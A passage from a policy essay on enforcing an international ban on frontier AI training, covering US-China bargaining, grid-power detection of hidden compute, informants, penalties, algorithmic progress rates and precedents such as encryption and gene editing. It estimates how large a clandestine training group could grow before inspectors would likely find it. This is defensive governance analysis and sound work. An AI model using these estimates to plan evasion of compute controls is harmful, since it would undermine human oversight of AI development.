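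Plan A's other safeguard is to spread the technology. The planners predict that, with every company's algorithms public, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident. He warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights without requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

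A commenter on the *AI 2040* essay argued more generally that governments carrying out any plan to limit AI and share power would always prefer to keep the limits and drop the sharing. One of the planners replied that several governments, some of them democracies, would still be far better than one dictator, and that rival plans have the same weakness. Both points are fair, but neither gives the governments a reason to keep the safeguards. The commenter thought only a complete shutdown could avoid the problem, presumably because it would leave the enforcers with no stronger AI to keep for themselves.

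### Inspection without agreement

Most of Plan A's mechanisms are meant to show each government whether the other is cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this gives neither a reason to sign. Washington and Beijing could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a shared system that exposed their research and constrained the Party.

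Friedman thinks the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths. The United States would have to direct private companies as quickly as China can, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. China would have to open military-linked work to independent auditors. Inspection cannot fully replace trust, because each side must still believe the other's first declaration of its chips and trust that the inspectors are not spies. The scenario allows about three years to bring nearly all the world's AI computing under this system. Friedman notes that, by the planners' own assessment, essential parts of the technology do not exist yet and work on several of them has not begun.

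The planners concede much of this. According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent. Zvi replies that agreements often look impossible until the reasons for them become compelling. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected governments to soon confine people to their homes and hand out trillions in cash. The pandemic shows how fast politics can change in an emergency, but governments took those measures within their own countries and did not need a rival's consent.

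Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would consent to an agreement because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees it that way. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. China may therefore be too confident to see a need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. The planner who replied to the paper admitted that the argument for Chinese consent would be weaker if China caught up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

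The essayist's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators consider this too dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president telephones Xi, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The essayist argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes by strength, as members of the World Trade Organization do when they agree to follow its dispute rules. Under Plan A, if the talks failed, the remaining step would be to destroy each other's data centres.

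A government could also threaten that step for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain from wrecking both countries' supply. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of dangerous AI progress might be a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt one side to strike first in a false alarm.

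The planner answered that his team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without one. They might, but a leader who has to put much of the economy at a rival's mercy will want to know the rules first. The draft agreement has more rules, including numerical limits, and sets up a council and a technical body. But the council's main decisions need both Washington and Beijing to agree, so a serious dispute could still end in the same telephone call.

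Friedman would start with much less: advance notifications, access to declared civilian data centres, and joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, in return for some relief from export controls. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged path that begins with transparency and confidence-building. They differ mainly over how much time there is. A gradual approach suits a danger that is decades away, but if superintelligence could arrive in 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deal, governments might complete only the early stages.

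### Which objections depend on strictness and length

Some of these problems would arise under any serious limit, and others only under a strict limit or one that had to last for decades. The comparison below is a judgement, since nobody has tried either kind of limit.

| Objection | A few years' limit on the largest training runs | A strict ban lasting decades |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Mostly at large data centres | Extends to researchers and small clusters, and perhaps to home computers |
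| Reckless developers gain the lead | Serious if a major power stays out | The same, with more time for outsiders to catch up |
| Power of the enforcers | Temporary, if governments give it up | Passes to leaders whom nobody has yet chosen |
| No lasting political agreement | One bargain between current leaders | The bargain must survive changes of government and of relative strength |
| Less learning about safety | Small | Large, if safety research needs stronger models |

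The last objection is that researchers learn to make AI safe by building it. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about the safety of Mythos, Anthropic's powerful 2026 model. Krier similarly says that stopping at GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have left the world worse off. This is a strong argument against the draft agreement, whose limit is below the scale of models that companies had already trained. It barely applies to Plan A, which would let AI reach the level of top human experts before a pause.

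However, waiting would also restrict freedom. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop before anyone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which would take more invasive measures. An early limit therefore restricts developers more but could restrict everyone else less. The team accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and leaders could always end it sooner.

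Buterin suggests that both sides postpone the choice by agreeing now on a list of alarming events, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, and becoming much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happened. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the events never to occur. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would honour the promise, since people have pressed ahead despite earlier warning signs. The list would also have to include events that come before the catastrophe, but MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

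### Whether harsh enforcement would create resisters

Severe enforcement might turn people who merely dislike a ban into people who help others break it. This is an inference, because no government has enforced such a ban. Alexander draws the nearest comparison in the debate, to the ban on cocaine, which he says led to no-knock raids and street searches in the United States and to drug cartels and paramilitaries abroad. The cartels grew because millions of customers kept buying. A secret AI laboratory would have few customers, and its members would more likely join out of conviction or for a share in a future advantage.

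Political conflicts may be a better guide to how people act out of conviction. In August 1971 the British authorities in Northern Ireland began imprisoning suspected militants without trial, many of them on poor intelligence. Deaths in the conflict rose from about 170 that year to nearly 500 in 1972. Internment was only one cause, but it angered many Catholics uninvolved in the violence, and in January 1972 soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march against it. AI researchers are not a persecuted minority in a divided society, and most have comfortable careers to protect. Still, an underground group needs suppliers who ask no questions and colleagues who keep quiet, and a wrongful raid or a blacklist could make more people willing to help in these ways.

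If this is right, the method of enforcement matters as much as the limit. Inspecting chip factories would give few people a personal grievance, but interrogating researchers or disabling home computers would give one to many more, including people who never intended to train anything. Compensating owners for confiscated chips and finding displaced researchers work that the ban allows would cost money, but would probably leave underground groups with fewer people to recruit.

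## Whether private groups could be found and stopped

Even with willing recruits, an underground group would need chips, electricity and a site. Police in a country that enforced the ban could look for all three, with help from banks, chip dealers and power companies. But the group might not need anything as conspicuous as a data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimated that training spread over many small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit. It put the cost at about $1.6 million at the draft agreement's threshold, rising to $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP.

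Nobody has done this at close to the higher scale. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level at which the draft agreement's ban begins, and estimates for bigger runs extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models. Rahman, who works at MIRI, wants to strengthen the draft agreement rather than abandon it. Because governments could not rely on spotting large buildings, they would need a register of chips, rewards for informants and inspections at short notice.

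A secret project also has a limited time to train a model, because if training takes too long, somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Rahman assumes that under a ban hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, methods by 50 percent and budgets by 3 percent. At those rates, the longest training run worth starting would take about two years, compared with four and a half months at today's rates of progress. A ban that slowed the field would therefore let a secret project train for longer, which would also give the police more time to find it.

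### What the electricity grid would show

Rahman doubted that anyone could find small sites by their heat or electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used American data to study electricity use and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Inspectors have to find all the chips and then check what the declared ones are doing. Parshall deals only with finding them, and starts from 16 H100s, the largest cluster that owners could keep unregistered under the draft agreement.

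In a working server, each H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the processors, memory and fans. Cooling adds roughly 60 percent, so a 16-chip site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some twenty average American households at 1.2 kilowatts each. That would overload the electrical connection of many ordinary houses, and the site would need extra air conditioning all year. Parshall therefore rules out homes and looks at businesses.

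The main source is a 2018 federal survey of 6,436 commercial buildings, chosen to represent the country's 5.9 million. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million, or 16 percent, use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so searching by power use alone would leave far too many buildings to investigate. The pattern of use narrows the search, because a training site runs around the clock at a nearly constant level, while most businesses close at night and average only about half their peak consumption. In a separate set of measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 had such a flat pattern in a typical month.

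If the same proportion held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 honest businesses would look like a training site and need a visit. The figure is rough because the measured buildings were mostly universities and public offices. Still, inspectors could check that many in a few months. A group that trained only during office hours would look more normal, but it would get half as much computation from its chips or need twice as many sites.

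Rahman's doubts about detection by electricity seem too strong for a site that has its own meter. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's municipal utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses. A Sacramento court ruled against the practice in November 2025. About 85 percent of American commercial meters already record consumption at least hourly, so a government could begin screening businesses without replacing most meters.

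### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A hidden site is much harder to find when it draws its electricity through the meter of a factory or hospital. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden site, since a larger jump in the host's consumption would stand out. By this rule, about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. Inspectors could not tell from electricity records which of them were hiding chips, so they would have to visit.

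Inspectors would need to find only one site to expose a run that depended on many. If S of N possible hosts have a hidden site and inspectors visit k hosts at random, the chance that they miss every site is about (1 − k/N)^S. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 sites of 16 chips each to finish in two years. If inspectors visited 5,300 of the 235,000 possible hosts in that time, or about 2,650 a year, they would have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 131. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 inspections of American workplaces a year.

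Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The table shows how many visits a year Parshall calculates are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Training run | Inspectors know they are looking for 16-chip sites | Inspectors do not know the size of the sites | Size known, but half the visits to a guilty host fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 40,000 | 48,000 |
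| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 6,700 | 5,300 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 800 | 530 |

An inspectorate the size of OSHA's would be enough for most of these cases, and a modern state could manage even the larger numbers. Parshall notes that Endesa, a Spanish power company, made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for a few racks of computers, but one company in a country of under 50 million people made fourteen times as many visits as OSHA does.

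The table starts at ten times the draft agreement's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A run at the threshold would need only one or two such sites, and by the same formula inspectors would have to visit around 100,000 hosts a year for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Random inspection is therefore nearly useless against the smallest banned runs. But these runs would produce models weaker than several that anyone can download now, so missing one would matter much less than missing a run a hundred times larger.

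At the other extreme, a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft agreement's threshold, would take 20,000 H100s about two years. The chips would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes, and satellites can readily spot facilities above about 10 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide such a load, and they are refineries, steel mills, chip factories and other plants that regulators already know well. If a group split the run among 16-chip sites, it would need about 1,300 of them, and fewer than 300 random visits a year would probably expose the run.

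### What the grid study leaves out

The most important gap in Parshall's analysis is that it excludes sites that generate their own power. A diesel generator would burn roughly 170 litres a day to run 16 chips, so somebody would have to deliver fuel regularly, and a large enough solar installation would be visible from above. Police could use these clues, but they wouldn't appear in a power company's records. Parshall also thinks newer chips, which do the same work with less electricity, would make detection harder without changing the broad result.

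The counts also assume that electricity data would reveal every site that added more than a fifth to its host's consumption. When Parshall tested the simplest possible screen, which looks for a lasting rise in monthly consumption, it missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Accounting for the missed sites nearly doubles the number of visits needed. If inspectors also failed to find the site on half their visits to hosts with a hidden one, they would need about 10,000 visits a year to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is still a third of OSHA's total, but more than 90,000 to catch a run of 10^25. Most of these corrections come from appendices that Parshall says an AI wrote.

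More sensitive methods exist, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole country. Equipment on the power lines that supply neighbourhoods can sometimes detect when a site switches on. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, and if each produced one false alarm a day, inspectors would receive six million a month.

The study also assumes that the government trusts its own grid data. In Brazil, nearly 7 percent of the electricity that distributors supplied in 2023 went unbilled because of theft, tampering or error, which would make a hidden site harder to pick out. A state that falsified the records to protect its own project would be a different problem, because no honest utility would be looking for the site.

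### Cannabis growers and Bitcoin miners

Police and power companies in British Columbia have searched for hidden loads of about this size before. Illegal cannabis growers there stole about 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2006 and 850 a year by the early 2010s, which cost the provincial utility, BC Hydro, about C$105 million a year. From police seizure records, Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting alone, which would mean about 4,000 sites. There would be fewer than half as many if cooling and ventilation used as much power as in an American model. In the late 2000s BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the total.

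BC Hydro then gave its customers smart meters and compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount the meters there recorded. Field crews investigated the discrepancies. By December 2015 the utility had 9,116 measuring points on the grid, most of them on equipment it already owned. It credits the programme with reducing theft by more than 80 percent, though an opposition politician disputed its figures. The meters themselves probably caused most of the decline, because theft had been falling since 2012, before the grid-wide comparison began.

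The precedent shows that a utility can find thousands of sites of this size if they steal power. About 40 percent of growers paid for theirs, so comparing supply with bills could not expose them, and some of the thieves may have started paying too. An AI group with millions of dollars of hardware would have good reason to pay its bills, so Parshall's screening of paying customers matters more to a ban than BC Hydro's search for theft. The theft that remained, a fifth of 850 gigawatt-hours, averaged 19 megawatts, enough for about 750 sites of 16 chips.

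China's ban on Bitcoin mining is less encouraging. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of the world's mining rebounded from almost nothing to 22.3 percent in a single month, September 2021. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity so quickly. The paper relies on location data from mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work, and suggests that many miners had kept going all along while disguising where they were. Some used off-grid electricity, the source that Parshall sets aside.

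The crackdown did push many miners abroad, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* puts the start of the decline in China's share well before the ban. That share has since fallen further, to 14.1 percent at the end of 2025 and 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the 2025 and 2026 editions of Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. But the world's mining has grown so much that this smaller share represents almost four times as much computing power as China had in September 2021. Much of that growth comes from faster machines, and the two organisations may measure differently. Even so, five years after the ban, China is still the world's third-largest mining country.

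Other governments have had similar trouble. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, and an official estimated that about 700,000 were still running.

Miners worked independently, so a raid on one did not affect the others, and each earned money from the first day. A training run ties its sites together for months or years before it produces anything valuable, and the records at one site may lead police to the rest. The Bitcoin figures are therefore a better guide to how many small, separate projects would survive a ban than to whether one large project would. However, miners had to contact public pools, which made them easier to trace. Investigators in Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses that way. An AI group would have no reason to use a service that the police could watch.

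### Informants and money

People may report a private group before anyone detects it from data on its electricity use. Parshall cites 2013 figures from five British power suppliers, collected before smart meters were common there. Only 8 percent of the suppliers' leads on electricity theft came from data analysis. Nearly half came from staff who read or serviced meters, and about a quarter came from tip-offs, the police and other sources.

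A training run spread over many sites needs many helpers. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a repair by hand about once a year, so a run with 130 sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own employees might also notice something odd. Suppose 150 people know enough to report the project and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them stay silent for two years is about one in 400, compared with about 80 percent if only five people know. The 2 percent figure is illustrative, and friends who share a conviction would be more loyal than hired electricians, but the number of people matters far more than small differences in loyalty.

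Rahman expects rewards for informants to work well against private groups and poorly against states, whose employees are harder for foreign investigators to reach and protect. The proposal is modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports and protects them from retaliation. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman wants the same for reports of illegal AI training. An underground group might have no money left to pay a fine, but the government could fund the reward by selling the group's chips to licensed data centres.

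Large purchases leave records too. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect a private buyer who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips in a market economy. American banks already watch for customers who split cash transactions into small amounts to avoid reporting rules, and auditors could look for the same pattern in chip purchases. Rahman would also make owners register clusters above a certain amount of memory, even if their speed was below the limit, and estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. Tracking purchases works best for chips bought after the ban. There might be no useful record of chips that a group bought earlier for cash or through companies that no longer exist.

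A register of all chips would help to close that gap, particularly if each chip could prove its location. Rahman rates such a register as the other highly effective measure against private groups. But the draft agreement leaves small numbers of loose chips unregistered. Secure location checks also cannot be added to most existing chips, though the gap would shrink as those chips wore out.

### From a suspicious site to a conviction

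An electricity bill that stays flat does not prove illegal activity. American law gives businesses less protection from searches than it gives homes, and inspectors can often get an administrative warrant without the evidence that a criminal search requires. The civil-liberties dispute over enforcement is partly about how far governments should use such powers.

Once inside, the inspector might find 16 chips that the owner was entitled to have. The draft agreement treats separate machines as one cluster if they work together over a network, so prosecutors would have to prove the connection or show what the machines were training. Rahman warns that this may not always be possible. Legislators could help prosecutors by requiring anyone who owned several such clusters to declare them all, with a penalty for leaving any out. A training run can continue after losing some of its sites, so Rahman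 recommends that inspectors coordinate their searches of all the suspected ones.

The bills in Washington and London propose up to 20 years and life in prison respectively. Parshall borrows a simple rule from the theory of inspections to show what penalties can achieve. A rational group will go ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

If a group has a 95 percent chance of being caught, going ahead makes sense only if it values success more than 19 times as much as it values avoiding punishment. A technician working for wages never will, but a successionist who thinks the future of intelligence depends on the project might, and a longer sentence would hardly change that. Heavy penalties are therefore most useful against hired helpers, and an offer of immunity might persuade one of them to testify.

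Prosecution is slow even when the authorities know who the suspects are. Parshall reports that a Russian power supplier in the Irkutsk region filed 1,491 lawsuits against illegal miners over five years and won 855. Two years later it still suspected more than 8,000 mining sites in the region. Those were disputes over electricity tariffs. Police and judges would presumably take a threat to human survival more seriously, but only if they believed in it.

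Suspects may also leave the country. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so every member of the agreement would need to make banned training a serious crime. Many countries, including France and China, do not extradite their own citizens. Treaties against aircraft hijacking and torture deal with this by requiring governments to either extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them. An AI treaty could require the same of its members, but it could not force countries outside it to return anyone.

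Governments may treat even very dangerous work leniently, as they did the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. After American and British intelligence exposed the network, Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004 and refused to let foreign investigators question him. A Swiss court convicted three of his suppliers in 2012, but none had to return to prison. Khan had powerful protectors and national prestige, which an AI group might lack, but his suppliers were private businessmen.

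An international court might act where a national one would not. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends studying the International Criminal Court because it is the leading example of a treaty body that enforces obligations on people rather than states. Pearce thinks two of its rules would be useful. The first, complementarity, gives national courts the first right to try a case, and the international court takes it only if they are unwilling or unable. The second requires members to help the court with arrests and evidence, which would matter if a company, its researchers and its chips were all in different countries. Pearce worries especially about a company that does banned work in a lax country and sells the results elsewhere, and would want some international body to follow the company across borders.

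Pearce acknowledges that the court is an imperfect model. It tries individuals, while many violators would be companies, and its crimes include genocide, which most people consider far worse than training a large model. Pearce also doesn't expect governments to give it jurisdiction over AI. The court also has no police, and when Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in 2024, the Mongolian government ignored its duty as a member to arrest him. The United States and China have never joined, and their leaders' declaration in Shenzhen was partly aimed at the court. The two countries would be more likely to accept duties to share evidence and to extradite or prosecute suspects, which need no new court and would cover most private groups in member countries.

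### How large a group could survive

A few friends with one 16-chip cluster could probably keep working indefinitely without being stopped. They would own nothing illegal, few people would know about them, and random inspectors would almost never visit. But their chips would need more than two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

With about 200 chips in 13 places, a group could reach 10^25 FLOP in two years, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The chips would cost about $6.5 million at 2025 prices, although Rahman, who assumes greater technical difficulties, puts the total cost at $31 million. One or two dozen people might be enough to do the work. If screening missed as many sites as in Parshall's test and half the visits to actual sites failed to detect them, 30,000 random inspections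 a year would have about a 60 percent chance of finding one of the sites in time. Informants and purchase records would improve the inspectors' odds, but a careful group of this size might well avoid being found in time.

A private group might start a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it would be unlikely to finish unless the authorities failed to act. Parshall's assumptions imply that the run would take about 2,000 chips, worth some $65 million, while Rahman puts the cost at $3.8 billion. Either way, the group would need more than a hundred small sites, or a few large ones that could hide in far fewer places. On the same pessimistic assumptions, 30,000 inspections a year would almost certainly find at least one site. More than a hundred people would probably know something about the project.

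Police sometimes fail to stop a group even after finding evidence against it. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and trained chemists, built a factory for the nerve agent sarin. The sect was too large to stay secret. Neighbours complained of strange smells in 1994, and police later found traces of sarin near its compound. But they were wary of confronting a religious organisation, and did not raid the compound until two days after members had released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

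Members of an AI agreement should expect some small groups to persist, and should concentrate on keeping them small. A project using more than 10^26 FLOP would probably need a government's protection. Whether a group limited to 10^25 FLOP could do serious harm depends on how capable a model it can build with that much computation, which increases as training methods improve and as stronger models become available to copy.

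## Whether knowledge and models can be restricted

A hidden group limited to 10^25 FLOP poses little danger if a dangerous model takes ten or a hundred times as much, but better training methods could close that gap without more chips. They could also undermine the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in log(100) / log(r) years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would therefore reach the agreement's limit in about 4.2 years if the need dropped threefold a year, and in about 1.1 years if it dropped sixtyfold. Barnett cites estimates across this range.

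Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but Barnett thinks controlling computing power would probably become infeasible once a single home graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Why the estimates differ twentyfold

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the pre-training of models released between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the gains from post-training. Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, tracked the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of scores on common tests. The yearly fall in that amount ranged from twofold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average with his own weights was nearly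 60-fold.

Readers objected that such scattered results show the method is unreliable, and that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. Scher accepted that the exact number is doubtful. Taking other evidence into account, he expects a 20-fold fall over a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit a fast rate. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher.

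Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the disagreement over how fast algorithms improve to thin data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and models soon reach the top score on any test, so researchers fit trends to a few data points. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Price data suggest a slower rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

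The researchers are also measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. A latecomer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so a reduction that comes partly from another developer's work looks like the result of a better method. Under a ban, nobody could legally train larger models for others to copy. The fastest rates therefore probably describe how soon others could reach the level where the leaders stopped, and progress beyond that level would be slower.

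Some improvements also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for most of the progress since the older design. In that case, developers achieved much of the measured progress by building bigger models, and a limit on compute would slow it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this conclusion depends on extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude.

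The table shows how much depends on the rate. The last column matters because the draft agreement lets owners keep 16 chips unregistered.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Origin of the figure | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption for a world with a ban | 11.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | Assumption in the draft agreement | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
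| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall expectation | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 8 months |

At any of the higher rates, a limit on chips alone would fail within a few years. A ban meant to last decades has to bring the rate below even the one Rahman assumes, or keep tightening the limit on chips.

### What a research ban would cover

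Under the draft agreement, an international office would sort sensitive research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. The prohibition also covers funding, teaching, hosting or publishing such work. Each country would set penalties and give scientists a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work, and place auditors in former AI laboratories.

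Inspectors could also look for evidence of violations in the training runs that are still permitted. Scher and colleagues want runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Tests of the finished models would show whether capability was gradually increasing. Neither check would help against a group that kept its discoveries away from monitored sites.

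The ban targets sudden advances as well as steady ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 in a paper of about a dozen pages, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Scher and colleagues also worry that a completely different approach might need far less computing. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

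American courts might not allow every restriction on AI knowledge and models. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether this rule violates the right to free speech.

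### A small profession and an underground network

In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They expect progress to slow immensely even if an underground network shared results, because companies would stop paying for the work, universities would lose their grants for it, and police would pursue the remaining researchers as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage.

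The small size of the profession supports the view that knowledge can be restricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, who then headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Fifty officials who each held 200 interviews a year could see all 5,000 staff twice a year. A government could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion annually, far less than the industry spends on chips. Barnett adds that a state would struggle to recruit well-known researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

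But these small numbers describe the people who can run an enormous project. An underground network might mainly need people who can make training on a few chips more efficient, and that group is probably larger. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think that millions, possibly tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of the field. They admit that work on alternative approaches might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss it.

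The best reason to expect a slowdown is that researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. A network of researchers who could exchange papers but not run large experiments would accumulate ideas without knowing which ones work on large models. They could still improve their training data, which Epoch AI's essay describes as a major source of recent progress and which may depend less on scale.

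Yudkowsky and Soares do not know whether AI that can build smarter AI is one breakthrough away or five. A network working at a hundredth of today's pace would probably need many decades to make five breakthroughs, but if only one is needed, somebody might make it sooner by luck.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The American attempt to contain strong encryption is a discouraging precedent. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, secretly worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange private messages without first agreeing on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford found the idea independently and published it in 1976, so secrecy preserved GCHQ's lead for only a few years.

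The United States then relied on export rules that generally let companies sell abroad only encryption software with short keys, typically 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with spare computers. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters of Zimmermann's program PGP published its source code on paper, carried the books abroad and scanned them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government took commercial encryption off its list of weapons in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

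Scher and colleagues cite the US export rules on encryption as a precedent for restricting research, because the rules held back private development until 1996. The rules did hold back ordinary customers. Many people outside the United States used weak encryption for years because it came with their web browser, although determined users could get strong encryption all along.

AI research resembles encryption in that a valuable method can fit into a short paper, scientists in many countries can understand it, and companies can make a lot of money from it. But anyone could test an encryption program on a home computer, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips. The United States also acted largely alone when it restricted encryption exports, so foreign companies sold what American ones could not. It never banned the research, and Americans remained free to study, teach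 and use strong encryption at home. An AI ban that covered research and most countries would close those gaps, but it would restrict scientific freedom much more.

### Gene-edited babies

Restrictions on editing human embryos have a better record. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited twins, born in 2018, and a third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally because China had no law specifically against what they had done. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

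The biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. Nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo by the end of 2025. As far as anyone knows, a technique that many fertility clinics could probably attempt had gone unused for more than six years.

The restraint may not last. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory in Beijing, where he said he would work on gene therapy. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million from investors, was researching embryo editing and had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules were looser. The company said it would not try to produce a baby unless research showed the method was safe.

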